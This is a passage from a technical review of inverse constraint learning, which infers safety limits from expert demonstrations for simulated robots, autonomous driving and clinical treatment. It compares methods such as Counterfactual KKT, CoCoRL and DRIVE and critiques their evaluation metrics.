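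They first describe learning from a single task as a game between two algorithms. The *policy player* seeks reward, and the *constraint player* picks the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert. Let J(π, r) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J(π, c) its expected total cost, π_E the expert's policy and F the family of constraints under consideration. The policy player solves

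$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in F}\left[J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\right] \le 0$$

The learner must therefore be at least as safe as the expert under every constraint in F. In practice the players take turns, as in Anwar and colleagues' algorithm. The constraint player looks for a constraint that the learner violates and the expert doesn't, and the policy player then maximises reward under the new constraint.

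Kim and colleagues consider it unrealistic to recover the true constraint, because no demonstration can distinguish two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. They instead guarantee that, if the true constraint belongs to F, the game yields a policy after enough rounds that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. This holds even if the expert is not optimal.

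A constraint inferred from a single task still tends to forbid too much. Learning algorithms often keep some randomness in the policy, so the learner has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

In the multi-task version, there is a separate policy and a separate known reward for each of K tasks, but only one constraint. The constraint player maximises the average difference in cost,

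$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c)\right]$$

and may choose only constraints that every expert satisfies. A state that looks forbidden in one task stays open if an expert needs it in another.

They tested this with a simulated Ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The ten tasks had different combinations of start and goal. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. On the 10-by-10 grid used to plot the results, it marked 15 of the 64 open squares as walls. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed, whether they took the average or the maximum. A single network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the walls on that grid.

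However, identifying a constraint exactly in this way requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 18,750 for a treatment model with 750 states and 25 actions. With fewer tasks, Kim and colleagues can guarantee only that policies do nearly as well as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind. Driving tasks vary naturally because people have different destinations. Sepsis treatment tasks probably vary less, since clinicians mostly pursue the same goal.

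### Reading a limit from where the expert stopped

Engineers in optimal control take a different approach to the same problem. They usually have equations for how the system moves, and they treat a demonstration as the solution to an optimisation problem with one unknown constraint.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if the expert's trajectory is optimal, any lower-cost trajectory that reaches the same goal and obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. Their algorithm samples such trajectories and divides the space into cells. It then looks for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every lower-cost trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell. They also allow for imperfect experts. If an expert's cost may be up to 10% above the optimum, a trajectory is certain to be unsafe only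 if the expert's cost exceeds that trajectory's cost by more than 10%.

A later version avoids the sampling by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem under mild assumptions. Suppose a driver pulls up behind the lorry and stops after x metres, although the reward r(x) is still rising by 1 per metre. The unknown constraint is c(x) = x − θ ≤ 0, where θ is the furthest point the driver may reach. The KKT conditions require a number λ such that

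$$-r'(x) + \lambda c'(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda c(x) = 0$$

Here r'(x) and c'(x) both equal 1, so λ must be 1. The last condition then requires c(x) to be 0, so θ equals x and the driver stopped exactly at the limit. Mathematicians call such a constraint *active*. If the reward had peaked at x, perhaps because the driver had reached home, r'(x) and λ would be 0. We could then infer only that the limit is at x or beyond.

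In a full trajectory, each action also affects later states, so the conditions include another set of multipliers for the dynamics, and the approach normally needs differentiable equations of motion. It needs very few demonstrations because a single stop can locate a limit. This assumes that the expert is at least locally optimal. If the driver stopped early out of caution, the method infers a constraint that does not exist.

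### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine the KKT conditions with neural networks. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, does not need equations of motion, a simulator or recordings of unsafe behaviour to learn a constraint. It works as follows:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
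2. Train a second network to represent the constraint, and penalise it when the demonstrations fail to satisfy an approximate, step-by-step version of the KKT conditions.
3. Take 24-step pieces of the demonstrations, alter the actions at random, and use the first network to predict where they would have led.
4. Keep the altered trajectories that score better than the expert's actions, counting both the reward over the 24 steps and the estimated value of the final state. Train the second network to treat them as violations.

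The fourth step uses the same reasoning as the lorry example. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better-scoring trajectory must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the predictions and value estimates are exact. Those conditions rarely hold in practice, so the researchers checked the selected trajectories against the true constraints. On five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the trajectories contained a violation.

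They also ran a simpler experiment in which only one number in the constraint was unknown. From one demonstration per system, a KKT method with learned dynamics estimated that number as −2.98 for a robot called HalfCheetah (the true value was −3) and exactly 64 for a quadcopter. For another robot, Ant, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, which wrongly excluded nearly a unit of safe space. ICSDICE, an offline inverse constraint method by Quan and colleagues from 2024, estimated −3.99, which wrongly allowed a similar amount of unsafe space.

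In four two-dimensional mazes, the full method had to find the shape of the forbidden region too. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as shared area divided by combined area. The overlap averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Controllers following routes planned with Counterfactual KKT's constraints spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even routes planned with the true constraint led to violations up to 6% of the time, because the controller cut across corners.

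The third experiment used five simulated robots with more complicated bodies. The table shows the average number of violations per 1,000 steps over ten training runs.

| Robot | What the constraint limits | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
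| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 35% to 97%, although results varied widely between runs, especially for ICSDICE. Counterfactual KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE in the second and third rows and less in the others. Both methods received 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE needed a further 200,000 from policies that sometimes broke the constraint. Counterfactual KKT did not use these extra transitions to learn the constraint, but Zhang and colleagues later used them to train the robots' policies in the table, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint rejected.

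Both parts of the method were necessary. With the altered trajectories alone, the constraint rejected all 200,000 transitions. With the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive for four of the five robots, and for the speed-limited Ant it accepted 99% of transitions when only 77% were safe. The complete method accepted 68% for the Ant and was somewhat too strict for all five robots.

The method still depends on a reward that is known and differentiable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a learned approximation, the Ant with limited joint speeds went from 15 violations per 1,000 steps to 67, even though they had trained the approximation to match the slopes of the true reward. The predictions are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the altered trajectories go. In the robot experiments, the random changes were so large that more than 60% of the altered action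 values would hit the limits of their range.

### Learning safe behaviour without recovering the constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) argues against judging feasibility over a whole trajectory. If each of 100 steps has a feasibility of 0.99, their product is 0.37, so the method treats a trajectory of almost certainly safe steps as doubtful. A single unfamiliar step can also rule out the whole trajectory, even if the next action would have restored safety.

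The SafeQIL algorithm trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations, rather than trying to recover the constraint, and builds that estimate into the value of each action. The policy earns the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also tries to keep the value of actions in an unfamiliar state below a bound taken from the nearest demonstrated state. An action that leads back to familiar states still scores better than one that doesn't, so the policy can learn to recover. The disadvantage is that SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, much as a model of data support does.

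### What each route needs

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Simulator or live trials | Unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Known, or learned from earlier demonstrations | Known | No | No |
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Not needed | Yes | Produced by the learner during training |
| Kim and colleagues | Known for each task | Not needed | Yes | Produced by the learner during training |
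| Chou and colleagues | Known | Known | No | Calculated from the dynamics |
| ICSDICE | Recorded with the data | Not needed | No | Dataset that may contain violations |
| Counterfactual KKT | Known and differentiable | Learned from demonstrations | No | Generated in the learned model |
| SafeQIL | Observed during training | Not needed | Yes | Produced by the learner during training |

All these methods need information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues avoid this need by assuming that all unseen behaviour is unsafe and mixing the demonstrated trajectories. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what experts did, and may perform very badly on a new task.

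Most of these methods need a simulator or known dynamics. This requirement is manageable in driving but rules them out in hospitals, where ICSDICE and Counterfactual KKT are the most practical candidates. ICSDICE can use the harmful decisions already in patient charts. Counterfactual KKT would need a model that correctly predicts how patients respond to doses they never received.

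## What an inferred constraint represents and when it misleads

If the drivers' rewards are known, as the calculation for the broken-down lorry assumed, ten drivers who never pass on the left are probably obeying a rule. But they might instead dislike the rough surface on that side, or all be taking an exit on the right just after the lorry. An algorithm given the wrong reward can return the same ban in all these cases, but the ban is useful on other roads only if the drivers were avoiding danger.

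### Several explanations for the same record

Liu and colleagues note in their benchmark that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume a known reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the ambiguity with an example that has one state, two actions and a limit that allows the second action at most three-quarters of the time.

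Suppose a hospital gives a drug to at most 75% of eligible patients because supply is limited, not because the drug is unsafe. Clinicians choose treatments with probability proportional to exp(reward), as the drivers did, and the charts show that exactly 75% of patients got the drug. Without the ration, the drug's reward would have to exceed the alternative's by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the ration, the difference could be 1.1 or anything higher, and the charts would be the same, because clinicians who value the drug more still have to stop at 75%.

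In general, if β = 1, the rewards that fit an expert's policy π_E have the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s) + u(s,a) + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here u is any *potential shaping* term, a change to the reward that does not affect behaviour. The sum covers the active constraints, those whose limits the expert reaches, and each λ_i can be any non-negative number. If no constraint is active, the sum is zero and the demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping.

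### A wrong reward becomes a wrong constraint

Fixing r in this formula removes much of the ambiguity, but any error in r then carries over into the inferred constraint. Suppose the analyst gives passing on the left a reward of 3 because it is quickest, but the drivers would miss their exit, so its real reward to them is −2. Without a ban, they would pass on the left only 1.3% of the time, so there is an 88% chance that none of ten drivers would do so. The analyst still calculates that a ban makes the demonstrations 55,000 times as likely as they would be without one.

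More data of the same kind makes this worse. If 100 drivers all avoid the left, the analyst's factor exceeds 10^47, even though there is a 27% chance that all of them would avoid it without any rule.

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) describes an autonomous car that detects the car ahead swerving. It assumes that the other driver shares its goals of following the road and avoiding collisions, so it infers an obstacle it cannot yet see. If the driver swerved to catch an exit, there is no obstacle. Briefly avoiding an obstacle that isn't there may be acceptable, but a permanent constraint based on the same mistake is harder to justify.

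They also warn that a larger forbidden region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's poor choices, which makes it look more likely than a small one. They therefore divided the states in their pendulum experiments into 100 cells of equal size, which makes the comparison fairer but does not correct a wrong reward. One application they propose is inferring joint limitations from the movements of people with low-back pain, but a patient who bends stiffly out of fear could appear to have a joint that does not bend.

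### When constraint inference becomes reward inference

Constraint inference can be even closer to ordinary reward inference than the formula suggests. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual nested problem for a single task:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\;\left[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\right]$$

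The algorithm searches for a cost c, a Lagrange multiplier λ that sets its weight, and a policy π. If the family of possible costs includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members, the algorithm can scale c directly and doesn't need to search for λ. It then searches for a penalty c that makes the expert's behaviour look best under r − c. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, with part of the reward, r, already known. The equivalence is exact if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features and the weights can take any value.

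The condition that a cost must remain allowed when scaled up excludes networks whose costs must lie between 0 and 1, such as the feasibility network of Anwar and colleagues, because doubling a cost of 0.8 takes it out of range. Hugessen and colleagues tried costs without an upper bound and added a term to keep them near zero on the expert's data. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. It also lets researchers infer constraints with existing offline algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which would help in hospitals, where a learning algorithm cannot experiment freely on patients.

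The disadvantage is that the result is a penalty rather than a limit, and as with the patrolling agent, a fixed penalty cannot guarantee the right mixture of actions. Suppose a risky manoeuvre earns 1 point more than a cautious one, and drivers may use it at most half the time. A penalty of 1 makes the two manoeuvres score the same, so always taking the risky one is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. For another driver who gains 2 points from the risky manoeuvre, the penalty would have to be 2, although the limit is the same.

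*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves two points for constrained Markov decision processes. Even with the original reward, a policy that breaks the limit can score as well as the expert's, and with a different reward, the penalty may also be the wrong size. In the paper's simulations, a version of inverse reinforcement learning produced unsafe policies even though it was given the true reward of every demonstration. This is consistent with Hugessen and colleagues' theorem, which is about explaining an expert's behaviour, not ruling out unsafe alternatives.

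### The point of no return

Even with the correct reward, an inferred constraint usually covers more than the harm itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found that inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube. This tube includes both the failure set, such as the space the lorry occupies, and the states from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it.

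Let F be the failure set and BRT(F) its backward reachable tube. Their lemma compares an expert who maximises reward without ever entering F with one who maximises reward without ever entering BRT(F), and concludes that both have the same optimal policies. The proof has two steps:

1. A policy that never enters F cannot enter the tube, because every state in the tube leads to F.
2. F is part of the tube, so a policy that never enters the tube never enters F.

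The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so for any given reward, the best policy is the same under both. Demonstrations of safe driving under one set of dynamics cannot show where inside the tube the harm begins.

A theorem then shows which of the two regions an idealised algorithm returns. The learner starts without constraints and acts with some randomness, so it has some chance of visiting every state. The algorithm then trains a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit state s, the best possible classifier is

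$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

The cost is infinite inside the tube, where the expert's frequency is zero and the learner's is positive, and finite everywhere else, where both frequencies are positive.

This assumes perfect optimisation, exact visiting frequencies, a constraint function that can take any shape, and an expert random enough to visit every safe state occasionally. The last assumption is easier to meet with several tasks, because the experts only need to cover the safe states together. The definition of the tube also assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as wind or loss of grip. A real driver may enter the tube and still avoid failure if those disturbances don't occur.

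Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two versions of a simulated car with a round obstacle. One version could turn and change speed about twice as fast as the other. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals and used Kim and colleagues' multi-task game to infer a constraint. They calculated the true tubes on a grid of eight million points for comparison. The inferred regions resembled the true tubes and, like them, were larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The car had only three state variables, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in real traffic.

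An agile robot can stop or turn almost instantly, so its tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, is barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier experiments often used such robots, which may explain why researchers thought they were recovering the obstacle itself. Recovering the tube is useful because barrier functions and other safety filters require it, and engineers normally have to calculate it from a known failure set.

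### From a dry road to a wet one

The tube depends on what the vehicle can do, so a constraint inferred from one vehicle or road may be wrong for another. A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres, so a collision is inevitable once the car is closer than that to the lorry, assuming the brakes act immediately and there is no room to steer around it. On a wet road with braking of 2.5 m/s², the distance doubles to 80 metres.

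Suppose an emergency braking system uses the dry-road limit on the wet road and starts braking 40 metres from the lorry. The car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The limit was correct for the dry-road demonstrations but is unsafe on the wet road.

The outcome is different if engineers train a new policy for the wet road and use the dry limit as its constraint. Because braking is weaker on the wet road, the policy has to start braking 80 metres away to stay out of the dry-road tube. Qadri and colleagues assume this kind of retraining in their analysis of transfer, and under it a limit from a more agile vehicle does not reduce safety. However, retraining requires an accurate model of wet-road braking and a policy that can satisfy the limit.

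They also argue that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a non-agile one too cautious. This does not follow from their assumption that the less agile system's tube contains the more agile system's tube. A car outside the larger tube can stay outside it indefinitely, and so also avoids the smaller one, as in the braking example. Applying a less agile system's constraint to a more agile one does cause excess caution. For example, a wet-road limit stops a car on a dry road from coming within 80 metres at 20 m/s, although 40 metres would be enough.

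As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints under several kinds of dynamics and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid, which should be closer to the failure set. For these two roads, that region is just the dry-road tube, so the estimate would need demonstrations from more agile vehicles to come much closer to the lorry itself. Engineers would then still have to calculate a new tube for each road.

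Another suggestion is to define constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics. An example might be the distance to the lorry divided by the current stopping distance. This ratio must stay above 1 on both roads, provided the car can estimate its grip.

### Safe behaviour that nobody demonstrated

Real drivers do not visit every safe state. Suppose all the drivers in a dry-road log who are travelling at 20 m/s start braking for comfort at least 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. Nobody is at that speed between 40 and 60 metres away, so the classifier forbids these states as it does those in the tube. The resulting 60-metre limit reflects both physics and the drivers' habits. It is too cautious on a dry road, yet a car that starts braking at 60 metres on the wet road still hits the lorry at 10 m/s.

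Even the multi-task game cannot correct a mistaken ban on safe states if no expert visits them in any task. Chou and colleagues' method avoids such bans by marking only states that are guaranteed to be forbidden, so it can miss some dangerous ones.

Lindner and colleagues take the opposite approach and allow only behaviour that the demonstrations prove safe. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not need to know the experts' rewards. It describes each demonstrated policy π_i by its average feature totals f(π_i), such as the seconds per trip spent above the speed limit, with later steps discounted. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features. Two policies that keep within a limit on such a cost can then be mixed in any proportion without exceeding it. The set of permitted policies is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations:

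$$S = \left\{\pi \;:\; f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, f(\pi_i),\;\; w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1\right\}$$

Suppose one safe driver spends 2 seconds per trip speeding and never follows too closely, while another never speeds but spends 4 seconds too close to the car ahead. A policy with 1 second of speeding and 2 seconds of close following lies halfway between them, so CoCoRL accepts it. A policy with 2 seconds of speeding and 4 seconds of close following lies outside the hull. It could be unsafe, because both drivers might be at the limit of what is allowed. A policy that does neither is also outside the hull, because the method does not assume that less speeding is safer.

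This caution is unavoidable without further assumptions. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration is optimal but that policy is unsafe, so the hull is the largest set they can guarantee to be safe. The guarantee covers average costs rather than individual trips, and it holds only if the features capture the danger and every demonstrated policy is safe.

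The CoCoRL experiments used synthetic demonstrations in a driving simulator of a four-way junction. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight on. In another, the car learned constraints among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies were safe in both tests and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the convex hull of the demonstrations, and the car fell back on a default controller that stops before the junction and earns no reward.

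Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They committed far more violations on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The straight-on test is also partial evidence against Kim and colleagues' objection that methods like CoCoRL can only repeat what experts did. The hull restricts feature totals, so a new manoeuvre is allowed if its totals match a mixture of old ones.

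### Experts who sometimes break the constraint

Lindner and colleagues' method assumes that expert drivers are safe, though they may be inefficient. One dangerous demonstration enlarges the convex hull of demonstrated behavior that the method treats as safe, so it also accepts mixtures that include the dangerous behavior. Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a single demonstration that violates the true constraint rules that constraint out.

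Liu and colleagues measured the effect of flawed demonstrations by making simulated experts take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of their trajectories contained violations. On the HalfCheetah robot, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward as this share rose. The performance of a plain classifier and an adaptation of GAIL deteriorated most. Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

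One way to tolerate some violations is to limit the average cost to a value above zero, so that an occasional lapse in the demonstrations does not contradict the constraint. The learned policy may then lapse too. The method also cannot determine from the records alone whether a clinician who exceeded a dose limit made a mistake or had a good reason.

Liu and colleagues also proposed learning a distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. For each state-action pair, their network outputs a Beta distribution, which assigns probabilities to feasibility values between 0 and 1. They train it by *variational inference*, which fits a manageable distribution q to the data D by maximising

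$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D\mid\phi)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\phi\mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\right)$$

Here φ is the feasibility. The first term rewards constraints that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises distance from an initial distribution p(φ). Having to satisfy constraints drawn from the fitted distribution makes the policy more cautious.

With clean demonstrations from five simulated robots, the resulting policies violated the constraint in between 0% and 59% of test runs. They did better than policies from Anwar and colleagues' method on four of the five robots. The distribution describes uncertainty about the constraint, but the likelihood still assumes that the experts obeyed it, so it is unsurprising that another method was more robust to violations by the experts.

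### Constraints with a stated confidence

Given a distribution, a user must still decide how cautious to be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Its network compares a trajectory with every demonstration and uses the similarities to produce a Beta distribution for the trajectory's feasibility. At 90% confidence, the method uses the value that the feasibility has a 90% probability of exceeding, rather than the mean.

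The effect depends on the amount of evidence. A Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean of 0.9, but its 90% confidence value is 0.77. With parameters 90 and 10, which represent about ten times as much evidence, the mean is still 0.9, but the confidence value rises to 0.86. More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

This also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the constraint gets too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. Eventually, fewer than 20% of trajectories violated the constraint in each case, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced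 both violations and reward.

The stated confidence level is not a guarantee. On a pendulum task, more than 30% of trajectories violated the constraint even though the confidence was 70%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the confidence level is the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, which differs from the share of trajectories that comply. If the inferred constraint is too loose, a policy could exploit that on every run.

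Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a known reward and infallible experts. Its confidence level covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. If the assumed reward is wrong or road conditions change, collecting more of the same demonstrations can increase the stated confidence in a constraint that is still wrong.

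## Constraints learned from driving data

Researchers usually use driving data to infer constraints on following distance, speed for the conditions, side clearance or when to change lanes. All of these depend on context. A fixed side clearance for passing a parked car works on most roads, but Rezaee and Yadmellat point out in *How To Not Drive* (2021) that it can leave a motion planner with no permitted path on a narrow road.

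Recordings of human driving are plentiful, but they don't include the smallest gap a driver would have accepted. Researchers therefore either choose a constraint and train artificial drivers to obey it, or learn constraints from human drivers without a known correct answer to check them against.

### A benchmark with known limits

Liu and colleagues chose the constraints themselves. They built a simulator from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, and cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. For each run, the simulator picks a scenario and a car for the policy to control, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The state has 76 numbers, including the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles, and the action has two. The car has to reach its destination in time without colliding or leaving the road.

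One version of the task limits speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and another requires a distance of at least 20 metres from other cars. The demonstrations come from expert agents, not the recorded drivers. Liu and colleagues trained these agents with reinforcement learning under the known limits and kept only the runs that complied. They then tested four methods of inferring the constraint from these runs.

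The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true limit and how much reward they earned before any violation.

| Method | Runs above 40 m/s | Reward, speed task | Runs closer than 20 m | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation of GAIL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

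The GAIL adaptation had the fewest violations, but it left the road much more often than the others, which explains its poor reward. The other three earned similar rewards, given standard deviations of 10 to 12 points. Of these, the method that learns a distribution over constraints broke the limits least often, but still did so in about a quarter to a third of runs. The methods were also poor at preventing collisions, especially in the distance task. When Liu and colleagues imposed both limits at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

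The limits are lenient. Traffic in highD averages about 30 m/s, and at that speed the commonly recommended two-second gap is 60 metres, while a 20-metre gap is only two-thirds of a second. Liu and colleagues also tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents that knew the limit often drove off the road to keep their distance. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s failed because many of the recorded cars already exceeded them at the start of the scenario. The researchers therefore chose limits that made the task workable, and obeying them doesn't make a policy safe.

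The benchmark tests whether a method can find a simple hidden rule when the demonstrators always obey it and pursue a known reward. A human driver's limits vary with the situation, and the driver sometimes breaks them, so the benchmark does not test whether a method can find those limits.

A low violation rate would not prove that a method had found the right limit, because the rate measures only the policy's behaviour. In a separate test on a 7-by-7 grid, most of the methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered were very different from the true ones and usually too large.

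### Following distance and lane changes from human data

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) did use the human drivers in highD, taking about 100 trajectories from one scenario to learn a cost that depends on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The constraint is "soft", meaning it limits the average cost over many drives, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Like Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, this one alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint, but it also tries to keep the human drivers' average cost below a fixed limit.

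The learned constraint requires a larger gap at higher speeds. The required distance between the centres of the two cars is about 60 to 80 metres at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 metres near 40 m/s, which is roughly three to four seconds of travel at either speed. Two earlier methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues, gave similar gaps at 20 m/s but required 160 to 180 metres near 40 m/s.

A gap of three to four seconds is much longer than the recommended two, and about five times the gap in the benchmark, which uses the same recordings. These drivers may have kept longer gaps because they had plenty of room. If so, the algorithm would penalize short gaps only because they were rare, as with the drivers who braked early for comfort.

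Gaurav and colleagues had no true constraint to compare against, so they could not calculate a violation rate. Instead, they checked how many of the human drivers' states the learned constraint marked as costly, and their method marked fewer than the other two methods. This check can expose a constraint that is too strict, but not one that is too permissive, because a constraint that permitted everything would mark no states as costly.

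Gaurav and colleagues also studied about 1,000 lane changes from exiD, another set of motorway recordings. When the car is far from the target lane, the learned constraint allows it to move only towards that lane. At 2.5 metres from the lane's centre line, the car may move sideways in either direction. This constraint is sensible, but it describes how to carry out a lane change rather than when one is acceptable. They had selected lane changes with no other vehicles nearby, so the data could not show how large a gap in traffic a driver needs.

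### Adding a learned constraint to a planner

Rezaee and Yadmellat kept a conventional motion planner and learned only the constraint. They learned it from the NGSIM dataset's overhead camera recordings of traffic on the US 101 motorway. They represented each situation as a set of images showing the road markings and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles in an area 16 metres wide and 64 metres long. The constraint can therefore depend on the surrounding traffic instead of imposing one fixed gap.

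Training repeats three steps:

1. The planner generates 91 candidate paths with different speeds and lateral positions, discards those that the current constraint forbids, and picks the one with the highest reward.
2. A second network, trained to reconstruct human driving data, checks the chosen path. If it reconstructs a step poorly, the step is unlike anything the human drivers did, and the algorithm labels it forbidden.
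3. The constraint network trains on these forbidden steps and on the human drivers' steps, which the algorithm labels as allowed.

In one example, Rezaee and Yadmellat placed the car too close to another vehicle. The second network left that vehicle out of its reconstruction, which produced a large error. The algorithm forbids only steps that the planner chose and humans did not.

With the learned constraint, the planner's collision and off-road rates were both below 1%. These measures do not depend on the constraint, so they are better evidence of safety than compliance with it. A 1% collision rate is still high for ordinary driving. If each test covered ten seconds, a 1% rate would mean a crash about every 17 minutes. The method also assumes that other vehicles continue on their recorded paths whatever the car does.

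Engineers can add the constraint to existing software and later change the planner's preferences, such as how strongly it avoids sharp acceleration, without retraining. But the method still needs a reward. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024) removes this requirement by learning to score a planner's trajectories as part of imitation learning, without a simulator. It reports that this improves closed-loop driving. Without a reward, though, it is harder to tell whether expert drivers avoid a maneuver because it is dangerous or just have no reason to make it.

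### Near-zero violation rates

The most striking number in this literature comes from Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, who report a soft-constraint violation rate of 0.0% on human driving data. DRIVE learns a cost φ for each transition from one state to the next, using the model

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) \propto e^{-\phi_\theta(s_t,\,s_{t+1})}, \qquad \phi_\theta \ge 0$$

The cost φ should be low for transitions that are common in human driving. A planner then looks for a trajectory that keeps φ at or below 0.05 and obeys hand-written limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the car in front.

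The violation rate is the share of time steps on which φ exceeds that same threshold. This metric therefore scores the planner against the constraint it was given, so a rate near zero shows mainly that the optimiser worked. The rate would be just as low if the learned constraint were far too lenient.

Geng and colleagues trained DRIVE on one recording from inD, a dataset of urban junctions, and compared it with three other planners on a second recording. The other planners were MDP-ICL, which combines constraint inference with reinforcement learning; constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method for constrained reinforcement learning; and beam search, which explores many action sequences in parallel. The table gives violation rates on the second recording. The DRIVE row uses the results the paper labels "Convex", which appear to be DRIVE's.

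| Planner | Learned constraint | Speed limit and equations of motion | "Collision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 0.08% | 5.84% | 3.31% |
| MDP-ICL | 0.06% | 5.25% | 3.28% |
| CPO | 0.08% | 5.61% | 3.45% |
| Beam search | 0.00% | 32.22% | 3.83% |

Beam search never violated the learned constraint but had by far the most violations in the next column. On the first recording, all four planners violated the learned constraint 0% of the time, so this measure hardly distinguishes between them. DRIVE had no clear advantage over MDP-ICL or CPO on the independent measures.

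DRIVE was again at 0.00% on highD and on rounD, a dataset of roundabouts, but its "collision" rates were 4.58% and 4.70%. These may not have been crashes, because the paper elsewhere defines the same constraint as a minimum distance of 10 metres from the car in front. The listed speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) is less than half the average speed in highD, so if it applied in that motorway test, the planner drove much more slowly than the traffic around it.

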